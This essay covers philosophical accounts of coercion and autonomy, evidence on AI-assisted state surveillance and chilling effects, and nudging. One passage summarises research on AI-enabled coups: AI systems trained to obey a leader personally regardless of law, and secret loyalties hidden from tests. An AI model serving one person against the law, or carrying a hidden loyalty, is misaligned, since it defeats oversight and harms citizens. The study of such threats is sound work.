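The novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982), who called her philosophy Objectivism, argued that nobody, including a government, may *initiate* physical force. She held that human beings survive by reasoning and acting on their conclusions, so a gunman who makes someone act against her judgement attacks her means of staying alive. The hero of *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) declares that "Force and mind are opposites; morality ends where a gun begins". Rand thought that people may use force against those who started it, and that governments should exist to carry out this retaliation under objective laws.

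In passages collected by the Ayn Rand Institute, Rand writes both that a rational mind "cannot be forced" and that force "paralyzes a man's judgment". These seemingly conflicting claims are compatible if she meant that a threat can't change people's beliefs but can stop them from acting on those beliefs. Both points are true, and Locke would have agreed that threats can't change beliefs. But this doesn't make force and mind opposites, because a gunman who threatens a woman in an alley relies on her reasoning.

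Zwolinski and Hicks, in *Debate*, disagree about how Rand gets from these claims to rights. Zwolinski accuses her of using "right" in two senses. She argues that it is right for a man to use his mind and work for his values, then concludes that he *has a right* to do so, which is a claim on other people rather than a judgement about him. Rand was also an egoist who thought that each person's own life was their standard of value, so she would need to show that respecting other people's rights is always good for oneself. Zwolinski doubts that it is, and gives the examples of keeping the money in a lost wallet and lying on a CV.

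Hicks defends Rand by arguing that people have to adopt principles to live well, rather than judge each situation as it comes. He adds that anyone can see that others are human, have the same general needs, and will be better off if everyone respects the same principles. This is a good case for having rights in a society, but it doesn't show that a person who is sure nobody will catch him has a selfish reason to return someone's wallet.

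In *The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand’s Philosophy*, Wright (2019) defends the principle by arguing that its critics beg the question when they assume that stolen goods benefit the thief. On Rand's view, something is of value to a person only as part of a way of living that can sustain him. A thief depends on other people's ability to produce things, and force damages that ability.

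This is easy to believe about a dictator who ruins his country's farmers, but much harder to believe about someone who steals once from a rich stranger. *From Defiant Egoist to Submissive Citizen* (Long, 2020) raises a similar difficulty. If virtue is only a strategy for survival, it is like a navigation device that usually finds the fastest route, and a driver who can see a quicker road has no reason to follow it. Long also points out that an egoist should care about how force affects its user, not its victim. He answers that dealing with others by persuasion is part of a fully human life, so someone who lives by force has a worse life even if he survives.

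The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) identifies a problem that remains even if Long is right. The main reason not to rob someone is that the victim is an end in herself, not that robbery would spoil the robber's life.

Rand's principle also depends on what counts as force. Zwolinski (2000), in *Force and Flourishing in the Objectivist Political Philosophy*, argued that people can violate rights without initiating force and can initiate force without violating rights. In his example, a thief finds an unlocked car and drives it away without touching anybody, while a landowner grabs a peaceful trespasser and handcuffs him. If force means physical contact, the landowner initiated force and the thief didn't. To get the result Rand wanted, we have to define force as violating someone's rights, including property rights. But then we can't explain what rights people have by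 saying that they are rights against force.

Rand described fraud and breach of contract as indirect force, because the wrongdoer keeps something without its owner's consent. But we can apply that description only if we already know who the owner is. Hicks replies that raw materials initially belong to nobody, so the first person to use them takes nothing from anyone. Even if that is right, what counts as initiating force then depends on a theory of property, which the importance of the mind doesn't settle. So whether a government's taxation is robbery depends on what people owned before the tax.

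### Coercion against coercion

A right to self-direction doesn't imply that the state should never coerce people. If the police aren't allowed to use force against a gunman who makes others obey him, he will go on directing their lives.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of this in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that everyone has a right to freedom, meaning independence from constraint by another person's choice, as long as it is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom under a universal law. Someone who acts wrongly hinders that freedom. Coercion that stops him hinders this hindrance, so it is consistent with freedom. An officer who disarms the gunman stops him only from doing something that would restrict others.

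Kant called a government that treats its subjects like children the greatest despotism imaginable, and he did not argue that the officer makes people happier on balance. Gewirth used a similar principle to argue that the state may stop and punish people who coerce others, because coercers deny their victims rights that the coercers must claim for themselves. But the state may use only as much force as it needs to protect the victims, and the punishment must be proportionate to the offence.

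It is not always obvious what counts as a hindrance. A woman who buys the last empty flat in a street stops everybody else from living there. We don't regard this as a wrong, but only because we accept a system of property that lets her buy it. Kant knew he needed an account of property, and much of his book is about property. Equality doesn't settle the matter either, because a law that confined everyone to their homes after dark would restrict them all equally. A Kantian can object that such a law must protect somebody's freedom, and that people on an evening walk threaten nobody's. This requirement rules out many bad laws, though a government can nearly always name some danger that a restriction would reduce.

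### Rules that people can plan around

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek asked how a state could coerce people while leaving them able to run their own lives. He defined coercion as making someone's actions serve another person's will and purpose instead of their own. A famous painter who charges a very high fee for a portrait coerces nobody, since customers can pursue their own purposes without one. The owner of the only spring in an oasis might coerce people by withholding water, because they can't pursue any purposes without it.

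Hayek thought the state had to use coercion to prevent worse coercion by private people, but could do much less harm by coercing only through general rules known in advance. Suppose the law requires every teacher to have a degree. The nurse can learn this, work out how long a degree would take, and decide whether teaching is still worth it. The rule resembles a fact about the world, like the distance to the nearest college. If an official instead decided each application as he pleased, she would have to plan around his wishes, and might hide opinions he disliked.

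General laws are still coercive in the sense used so far, because they threaten people with penalties. But Hayek was right that a known penalty for a definite act interferes with deliberation much less than an unpredictable one. People can avoid most penalties by not committing the act. Hayek admitted that they can't avoid taxes or conscription in this way, though they can foresee them.

But predictability isn't enough. If a general, well-known law forbade everyone to leave the country, people could plan around it, but their plans would be much more limited. Ronald Hamowy, an early critic of Hayek's book, objected that general rules can be as oppressive as particular commands. Hayek's main safeguard was that lawmakers must live under their own rules, so they will seldom forbid what people reasonably want to do. This works only if lawmakers want much the same things as everyone else. Hayek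 recognised that religious zealots might gladly impose on others a rule that they themselves enjoyed keeping.

### Do people also need schools and money?

Nobody threatens the man in Raz's pit, but he can't direct his life. For reasons like this, Gewirth and many others conclude that self-direction requires resources as well as safety. If people have a right to whatever they need to act successfully, others may sometimes have to help them.

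Gewirth limited this duty to cases where someone can't secure what she needs by her own efforts and others can help without a comparable loss to themselves. When two rights conflict, the right to whatever people need more in order to act takes priority. A person should ruin her clothes to save a drowning child, because life matters more to the child's agency than clothes do to the rescuer's. By the same reasoning, the state may tax the rich to pay for basic health care and schooling for the poor, but it doesn't have to satisfy every wish. Gewirth thought that living permanently on welfare payments was bad for people's autonomy and self-esteem, and he wanted the state to help recipients earn a living.

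He went on to defend a right to employment and an economy in which workers control the firms they work for. These proposals are much more doubtful because they depend on how such firms would perform and whether people would want to work in them. Gewirth accepted that there might be rational arguments for other arrangements and said that voters should adopt his only after free discussion.

Rasmussen and Den Uyl reject all positive natural rights. In Reason Papers, their critic Paul Gaffney used their own baseball analogy against them. He conceded that the other players and the league don't have to supply a player's equipment, but argued that nobody can play without any and that a human community may also have minimum conditions, which leaves room for positive rights. Rasmussen and Den Uyl welcomed the concession but replied that the analogy eventually breaks down, because baseball is entirely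 a matter of convention. They think a right to other people's help would violate the self-direction that rights exist to protect, presumably because those people would have to work for purposes they hadn't chosen.

Tosi asks why norms should secure the possibility of flourishing but never promote it. One answer might be that flourishing consists in using practical wisdom, so others can help only by not interfering. Tosi finds this implausible because many people need external goods to live well, as an entrepreneur needs capital to start a business. The same problem arises even if we care only about the possibility of self-direction. An adult who never learned to read has fewer possibilities than one who did, even if nobody has interfered with either.

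The distinction between protecting people and helping them is also hard to maintain because someone has to pay for police and courts. Rand hoped that citizens would fund them voluntarily. Long reports Wright's suggestion that if no voluntary system could work, refusing to contribute might count as initiating force, since it would endanger everyone's rights. Long calls this a "dangerously Orwellian extension of the concept". By the same reasoning, he argues, refusing to pay for education, food production or bridges could also count as initiating force, because the state can't function without those either.

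Long means this as a reason against compulsory payment of any kind. People who think that a state must have police, and that donations won't pay for them, can draw the opposite conclusion. If protecting self-direction justifies a tax for courts, it is hard to see why it could never justify one for teaching children to read. The two taxes still differ, since courts also protect the taxpayer, while reading lessons mainly benefit someone else's child. This is a reason to keep such taxes moderate and spend them on what people need for almost any life, but it is a weak reason to have none. An income tax, unlike an order to do a particular job, also leaves the taxpayer free to choose her work and how to spend the rest of her money.

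### Assault, schooling and compulsory belief

A ban on assault is the easiest law to justify. It hinders a hindrance to freedom, as Kant required, and protects what Gewirth thought everyone needs to act. Rasmussen and Den Uyl can defend it as a condition of self-direction, and Rand as retaliation against people who start violence. It also has the form Hayek wanted, because anyone can learn what it forbids and avoid the penalty. The ban still takes an option away from someone who wants to hit his neighbour, even if he has deliberated carefully about it, so the need for self-direction can't forbid all coercion. That need also limits how the state enforces the ban, since ten years in prison for a slap would damage the offender's life far more than the slap damaged the victim's.

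Compulsory schooling is a harder case because it coerces several groups of people. Children have to attend, parents have to send them, and taxpayers usually have to pay. The child is the one who will have to live with the result, but Rand's hero treats a child's education as if it belonged to the parents when he compares a politician who demands people's "children's education" to a highwayman.

Children also need teaching before they can judge well for themselves, so the usual objection to overriding someone's judgement is weaker for them. Hicks, who defends Rand on rights, accepts that parents have an obligation to provide for a child until adulthood. If that includes making sure the child learns to read, the state could enforce the obligation on the child's behalf, much as it protects a child from violence at home.

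This argument is a much stronger case for requiring that children be educated than for state schools. Mill thought the state should require education but feared that it would make people alike if it also provided most of the schooling. He proposed public examinations, with a modest fine for a father whose neglect caused his child to fail. To keep the state from influencing opinion, the examinations would cover only facts. On disputed subjects, a child might have to know who held a view and why, but not whether it was true. Hayek also accepted compulsory education up to a minimum standard but doubted that governments needed to run the schools.

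The case for compulsion also weakens as children grow up. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, because further schooling conflicted with their religion. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what all the children wanted. His objection is a good one from the standpoint of self-direction, because a fourteen-year-old can have a view about her own future. Her parents' freedom of religion is a poor reason to take her out of school if she wants to stay, though the state also needs a stronger argument to keep her there against her will than it would for a six-year-old.

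Suppose a law orders every adult to declare once a year that the national religion is true. The declaration takes a minute and compulsory schooling takes thousands of hours, yet the declaration is much harder to defend. Someone who stays silent about religion doesn't hinder anyone's freedom or deprive anyone of what they need in order to act. The law also can't make her believe, for the reason Locke gave. It can only make her say what she doesn't think, which leaves her neighbours less able to find out what anyone thinks.

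The law could still be general, public and equally binding on everyone, including the lawmakers, so Hayek's formal requirements don't exclude it. The objection has to be to what the law requires. People can't comply with it just by leaving one another alone, as they can with a ban on assault.

A ruler might reply that religious division leads to civil war, and that a common declaration keeps the peace. If that were true, requiring it might prevent much coercion. But he would have to show that refusing to make the declaration endangers people. Showing that some of those who refuse are violent would not be enough, because he can already punish violence.

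West Virginia expelled Jehovah's Witnesses' children who refused to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the American Supreme Court ruled that a state could require pupils to learn about the country's history and government but could not make them declare a belief. A child who has studied the constitution can use what she has learned to criticise it, and she does not have to say that she agrees with it.

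## How does AI change a government's power to coerce?

A law ordering everyone to profess the national religion does little harm if nobody enforces it. Enforcing it takes labour, because officials have to find out who stayed silent, decide whom to pursue, and fine or arrest them. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people.

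AI makes surveillance easier because software can go through recordings and messages that nobody had time to examine. A facial recognition program, for example, finds the faces in a video, turns each one into a list of numbers, and compares it with the lists stored for known people. If two lists are close enough, it reports a match. Similarly, language models can pick out the few complaints about a minister from a million messages.

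AI also helps officials choose whom to pursue, since a program can combine phone locations, purchases and friendships to rank people by how likely they seem to cause trouble. This matters to dictators because, as Xu (2020) explains, they usually don't know how much each citizen dislikes the regime, so they can't tell whom to punish and whom to win over with favours. A ruler who learns the names of a town's ten organisers can arrest them and stop trying to please the town.

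So far, AI has changed enforcement least. Software can issue a fine or refuse someone a train ticket, but searching a house or making an arrest still takes people.

### A higher chance of getting caught

Suppose the government bans a demonstration against hospital cuts. Going is worth 6 units more to a nurse than staying at home, and the penalty if she is detected is 20 units. If p is her chance of detection, her expected penalty is 20p, so the threat deters her when 20p is greater than 6, or p is above 30 per cent.

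When the police can identify only one demonstrator in ten, she expects to lose 2 units, so she goes. If facial recognition raises her chance of detection to 60 per cent, she expects to lose 12, so she stays at home. The government has deterred her without passing a new law or punishing anyone. To deter her without better detection, it would have to raise the penalty above 60 units, which might shock the public or the judges. Few people calculate this precisely, but criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

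The nurse's decision also affects what other people decide. A colleague who values the demonstration at 14 units would still go if she expected to lose 12 by going. But a demonstration is worth less when few people come. If the nurse and others stay away, and its value to the colleague falls to 10, she will stay at home too.

Better detection is welcome when the law protects people's freedom, as when it deters burglars. But it is dangerous because it helps enforce bad laws equally well. In countries that banned homosexuality, many gay people escaped punishment only because the police couldn't find out what they did in private.

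### Why people avoid what the law allows

The nurse knew that the demonstration was illegal, but people often don't know what officials are looking for or how they will interpret what they find. Suppose she wants to read about a banned organisation. Reading about it is legal and worth 2 units to her, but she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials who noticed would hold it against her and impose the same penalty of 20 units. If they notice one reader in ten, her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 20, or 0.4 units, so she reads. If they notice six in ten, it rises to 2.4 units, which is more than the reading is worth to her, so she doesn't read.

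This is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they fear that someone will watch or punish them. Hayek's remedy, general rules known in advance, doesn't help much because the nurse can't plan around a rule if she is unsure that officials will keep to it. Chilling effects also damage deliberation more directly than an ordinary threat, such as a gunman's, which still lets the victim weigh her options. People who are afraid to read, ask questions or argue have fewer facts and ideas to consider when they decide.

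Chilling effects are hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people didn't do. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) looked for one by comparing monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013. That month, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked about the agency's internet surveillance. Between January 2012 and August 2014, average visits fell from about 2.8 million a month before the news to 2.2 million afterwards. After excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, Penney estimated an immediate drop of just under 25 per cent. Visits to the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, then began falling by about 26,000 a month.

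Visits to all of English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent at the same time, so surveillance may explain only the remaining 10 points. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. In the most careful comparison, visits to the sensitive articles fell by 25 per cent and visits to the others by 7 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the news deterred some readers, though Penney had no true control group because the news reached everyone at once. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks.

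Newer studies avoid these problems by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government has intercepted internet traffic and hundreds of people died in the unrest of January 2022. Some participants read that the government might be able to see what they did online, others read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. The reminder of surveillance reduced answers to sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The promise of privacy made no detectable difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it.

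The overall effect of 3.3 points is small, but it was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. The people who fell silent were therefore disproportionately those others might have learned from. Everyone in the control group also lived in Kazakhstan and knew what its government was like, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder.

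For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 internet users in democratic Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks. Each time, participants were randomly assigned to read either a news story that mentioned data tracking or one on the same topic that didn't. After reading about tracking, they rated their comfort with sharing their opinions 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23 per cent.

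However, the stories sometimes differed in other ways. In one pair, the control story was about abortion bans in American states, and the other was about women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared that someone might use the data against them. The second story gave readers a reason to worry about that topic in particular. People who happened to receive more stories about tracking were also not consistently less comfortable over the full six weeks. So the study supports a small, temporary effect, and gives little sign that such effects build up. But six weeks of news stories are very different from years under a government that arrests people, which no experiment has tested.

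### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether AI helps a government suppress opposition. It combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Police forces and other security agencies signed 28,023 of these contracts with makers of facial recognition. One city police department in the north-east ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

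Local authorities bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and by nearly 0.4 when the analysis included only unrest traceable to the weather.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because cities with more unrest buy more of the technology, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in places with one standard deviation more facial recognition. When the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by institutions such as hospitals and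 schools.

The last comparison suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from competent local government. But the estimate for facial recognition alone is only just statistically significant, and in some versions of the analysis it narrowly misses significance. Police purchases, unlike the weather, aren't random, and cities that bought more may also have cracked down in ways that the researchers couldn't observe. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

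The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of winning their first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own people may therefore improve the technology and make it more available to other governments.

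*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, helps explain why cameras alone do so little. It uses 8.2 million street photographs to map China's cameras and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some of it seems to have moved just beyond that distance. Cities with more facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. Cities don't buy the technology at random, so the link may not be wholly causal. If this explanation is right, the example of the nurse covers only part of what AI does, because the police may never need to deter her if they have already detained the people who would have told her where to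 go.

### What governments are doing

In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described how Iran enforces its law that women must cover their hair. Police officers and approved members of the public can use an app called Nazer to report a car in which a woman is uncovered, by entering its number plate, the place and the time. The system texts the owner a warning, and the police may impound the car after repeated reports. The app relies on informers, as the Stasi did, and automates the paperwork, which takes hardly any AI. The mission also found that the authorities had flown drones over public places and installed facial recognition at the gate of a university in Tehran.

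Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that immigration agents in the United States scan people's faces with a phone app and obtain health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2022, Karpa and a colleague had asked Americans about an imaginary system that would combine such sources to prosecute lawbreakers, telling some participants that it could identify people at unauthorised protests. Park (2025), in *Nervous about Trump’s protest surveillance?*, a guide from a group that campaigns against surveillance, reports that the Department of Homeland Security used drones to film the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Even if the government does not identify everyone in a crowd when it films them, it can keep the film and search it later, so a demonstrator has to consider what future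 officials might do as well as present ones.

Some reports overstate AI's role. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs that they supported Hamas. At a trial that summer over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics, an official testified that analysts had taken most of the names they investigated from a private website. The students had good reason to be afraid whether or not AI had picked them out, and a federal judge ruled in September that the government had unlawfully suppressed their speech.

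People exaggerate most about China's social credit system. China has no single national score that rates citizens on everything they do, though Western accounts often describe one. "Social credit" is a name for many loosely connected schemes, most of which check whether businesses pay their debts and follow regulations. Some cities have tried scoring their residents, usually with minor rewards, and a company linked to the retailer Alibaba has run a separate commercial score. The system most clearly coerces individuals through a blacklist of people who haven't obeyed court judgments, often about debt. By the end of 2018, blacklists had stopped people from buying 17.5 million plane tickets. Enforcing this heavy penalty doesn't require AI, only court records and identity numbers.

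Chinese surveillance also depends on people much more than its reputation suggests. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the China Media Project that facial recognition was not very useful during the pandemic lockdowns, because everyone was indoors. The authorities monitored phones and relied on wardens who each watched a small "grid" of households. According to SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes*, these wardens regularly visit people whom the authorities consider a threat, record who moves in and out, and try to settle complaints before anyone acts on them together. They lose points and pay if they fail. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) concludes that other authoritarian governments can buy Chinese equipment cheaply and will watch their people better with it, but can't match China's capabilities without an organisation like the Communist Party's.

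### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A government that needs many people to enforce its orders is vulnerable if they refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and enough members got into the building to vote against the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it gave the soldiers and police some of the credit for the vote, along with the citizens who had protested.

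Even dictators have needed many people to run ministries, collect information and fight, and those people could refuse, leak plans or demand something in return. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the same work, so that a leader would need far fewer accomplices. A head of state might have AI systems built to obey him personally, regardless of the law. Someone with access to the systems' training might give them a secret loyalty that tests didn't reveal. Or a few people might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

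An illegal programme is more likely to stay secret if fewer officials are involved. Suppose it needs 1,000 officials, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 20 officials remain, the chance rises to 96 per cent.

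The argument is strongest for office work such as reading messages and drawing up lists of suspects, which language models can already do. It is more speculative about soldiers, because no government yet has robots that could occupy a city. Evidence from China suggests partial replacement. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, but a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs, presumably because someone had to deal with what the software found. Desk workers can also refuse orders, though obeying may be easier for them than for an officer facing a crowd. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), from the United States Institute of Peace, warned that digital tools give peaceful movements fewer chances to win over a regime's supporters.

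Developers can also train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and unlike a conscript, the system has no family that a dictator can threaten. But a government can retrain a system it controls or switch to one that obeys, so the refusal has to come from whoever controls the system.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded full access to the models of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that the department might use them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry in the name of national defence. The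 department confirmed the label in a letter of 4 March, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), and Anthropic went to court.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that labelling it a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order also covered instructions for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and for military contractors to stop unrelated business with it. But the Pentagon can still drop Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

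The dispute was about what the department might do with the models, and it is not evidence that mass surveillance was taking place. It does show that a company can refuse a government and win in a country with independent courts. Even there, the refusal protects citizens only if other suppliers also refuse.

### Errors, courts and evasion

Punishing the wrong people weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, the nurse would gain 6 units by going, but she stayed at home because her expected punishment was 12 units if she went and zero if she stayed. If the system were so inaccurate that it also punished 35 per cent of the people who stayed at home, her expected punishment for staying would be 7. Going would then add only 5 units of expected punishment, less than the 6 she gains, so she would go. A ruler who wants obedience therefore has a reason to want accurate surveillance.

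Facial recognition's error rate depends greatly on how the police use it. London's Metropolitan Police reported only ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. In Detroit, officers arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to his driving licence photograph. Greater accuracy would have helped Williams, but it would not help someone targeted for going to a demonstration.

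Courts can restrain surveillance. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom they could look for with facial recognition and where they could use it. Chilling effects are harder to challenge in court. As Penney recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 1972 that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to the National Security Agency's surveillance because the feared harm was too speculative. Someone who decided not to read an article can seldom prove what she lost, and if the surveillance is secret, she can't prove that anyone was watching her.

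Protesters can wear masks and leave their phones at home to avoid surveillance, but Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* reports that companies now sell facial recognition designed for masked faces, and that several American states and counties ban masks. Hiding also works against the purpose of a protest, which is to be seen. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 paper from the Austrian research institute oiip, leaves open whether protesters who shield themselves can have as much political effect as a mass demonstration, or whether surveillance will give governments a lasting advantage.

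People sometimes resist surveillance by turning out in large numbers. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest's Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The police banned the march, but at least 100,000 people joined it in June, and the police later said they would not take action against them. Cameras could have recorded most of the faces, but fining the whole crowd would have been slow and unpopular. The tactic is much riskier where the penalty is prison, or where the police detain the organisers first.

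Surveillance can also leave a government knowing less about what its citizens think, because people hide their opinions. Officials then see obedience and may mistake it for support. A 2021 article in The Diplomat argued that China's monitoring of its citizens would eventually backfire, and noted that revolutions tend to surprise everyone. This is possible, but a government that can identify organisers early may survive a lot of hidden discontent.

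Citizens can also use AI to watch the state. In 2025 activists used it to reconstruct the faces of masked American immigration agents from photographs and searched the internet for matches, although many of the matches were wrong. AI can also help journalists search leaked documents or find prison camps in satellite images. These uses make it harder for officials to abuse people anonymously, but the state still has the advantage. Its agents may be able to arrest an activist the same day they identify her, while she has to hope that a court or an employer will act after she publishes an agent's name.

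## Can AI steer people without coercing them?

Arrests and fines change what people do by making some of their options worse. Governments, companies and campaigners can also influence people while leaving every option as good as it was, and AI makes several ways of doing this cheaper or more effective. How much each method harms autonomy depends on how it works.

### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a hospital wants to keep the nurse who is thinking of becoming a teacher. It could use rational persuasion by showing her accurate figures on how many nurses regret leaving. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and lets her weigh them. The hospital could nudge her by renewing her contract automatically unless she fills in a form. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably affects what people choose, without removing any option. The hospital could manipulate her by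 sending her photographs of frightened patients after every night shift, because she tends to give in when she is exhausted. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning without threatening her. Or the hospital could coerce her by threatening to give her a bad reference.

| Influence | Her options | Her information | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Unchanged | Better, if the reasons are good | She weighs the reasons herself |
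| Nudge | Unchanged, though some may take more effort | Often unchanged | She may never consider the matter |
| Manipulation | Unchanged | Often false or misleading | Someone exploits its weak points or avoids it |
| Coercion | Worse | Usually accurate about the threat | She reasons about how to avoid the penalty |

The line between defaults and manipulation is blurred. Automatic renewal works mainly because people never get round to filling in the form to opt out, so it also bypasses reasoning. A hospital that hid the form would be manipulating its staff. An ordinary default is easier to defend because anyone who looks can see it and easily reverse it.

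A lie can steer someone as firmly as a threat. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, compare an employer who will dismiss a worker unless she puts in unpaid hours with one who falsely tells her that the firm will fail without them. In each case the worker acts on a wish of her own, to keep her job or to save the firm, but they deny that either choice is autonomous. The liar does more damage in one respect. The threatened worker knows what her employer is doing and can complain or look for another job, while the deceived worker, however carefully she thinks, is reasoning from a false premise that her employer supplied.

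### Sunstein's defence of nudges

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, thinks it is pointless to object to nudges in general. He argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that nature, the weather and custom all nudge people. An employer with a pension scheme, for example, can enrol new staff unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone decide. Only making everyone decide avoids setting a default, but Sunstein notes in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017) that it overrides the wishes of people who would rather not choose. The gambling experiments described earlier suggest there are many such people.

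Sunstein argues that since some arrangement has to exist, officials may as well pick one that makes people better off. He rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as keeping a government in power, and says officials owe citizens transparency.

Koralus accepts that forms need defaults and that nobody could think through every choice, but denies that this makes nudging inevitable. Many old towns grew up without a plan, and it isn't useful to call their layout urban planning. Similarly, a form can have a default without anyone having chosen it to change people's behaviour. Koralus adds that any government that isn't totalitarian must distinguish between acting and leaving people alone. This seems right. If defaults are unavoidable, the existence of one isn't enough reason to complain, but an official who sets it to change people's behaviour still has to justify that change.

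### Do nudges work?

How much the dispute matters depends partly on how well nudges work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged.

But researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), and the average effect fell to 0.04. It was zero for nudges that give people information, and an uncertain 0.12 for those that change the structure of a choice, as defaults do. They concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work, although the effects varied so much that some might.

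Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this variation matters more than the average. About 91 per cent of published estimates are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because the curve is centred near zero, it implies that nearly as many nudges backfire as succeed, and that most of the failures went unpublished. The data would also fit a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot.

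By the blog's calculation, the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model average 0.26. The positive effects in any distribution have a positive average, even when the whole distribution averages zero, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. It helps an official only if she can tell beforehand which nudges will work.

Government records avoid the problem of unpublished failures. Two American nudge units kept reports on all 165 trials they ran between 2015 and mid-2019. In the randomised trials, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by about 1.4 percentage points on average. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses. The small average effect in that synthesis also became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

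A typical official letter or form therefore changes the behavior of few people, and calling it a serious threat to their autonomy would be an exaggeration. But if nudges work much better on some people than on others, a system that learned which nudge works best on each person might have a much larger effect.

### Choice engines

Sunstein hopes that AI will steer people for their own benefit without coercing them. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he proposes "choice engines", tools that recommend options after people supply information about themselves. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. For cars or pensions, an engine could also correct for the tendency to give too much weight to the present, which also keeps some smokers from quitting.

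Uniform nudges often affect the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can change habits more among people with good self-control than among people who lack it, and in one large sample the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Sunstein points out that such a label could make choices healthier on average and still leave people worse off overall. An AI choice engine could warn only the people who would benefit.

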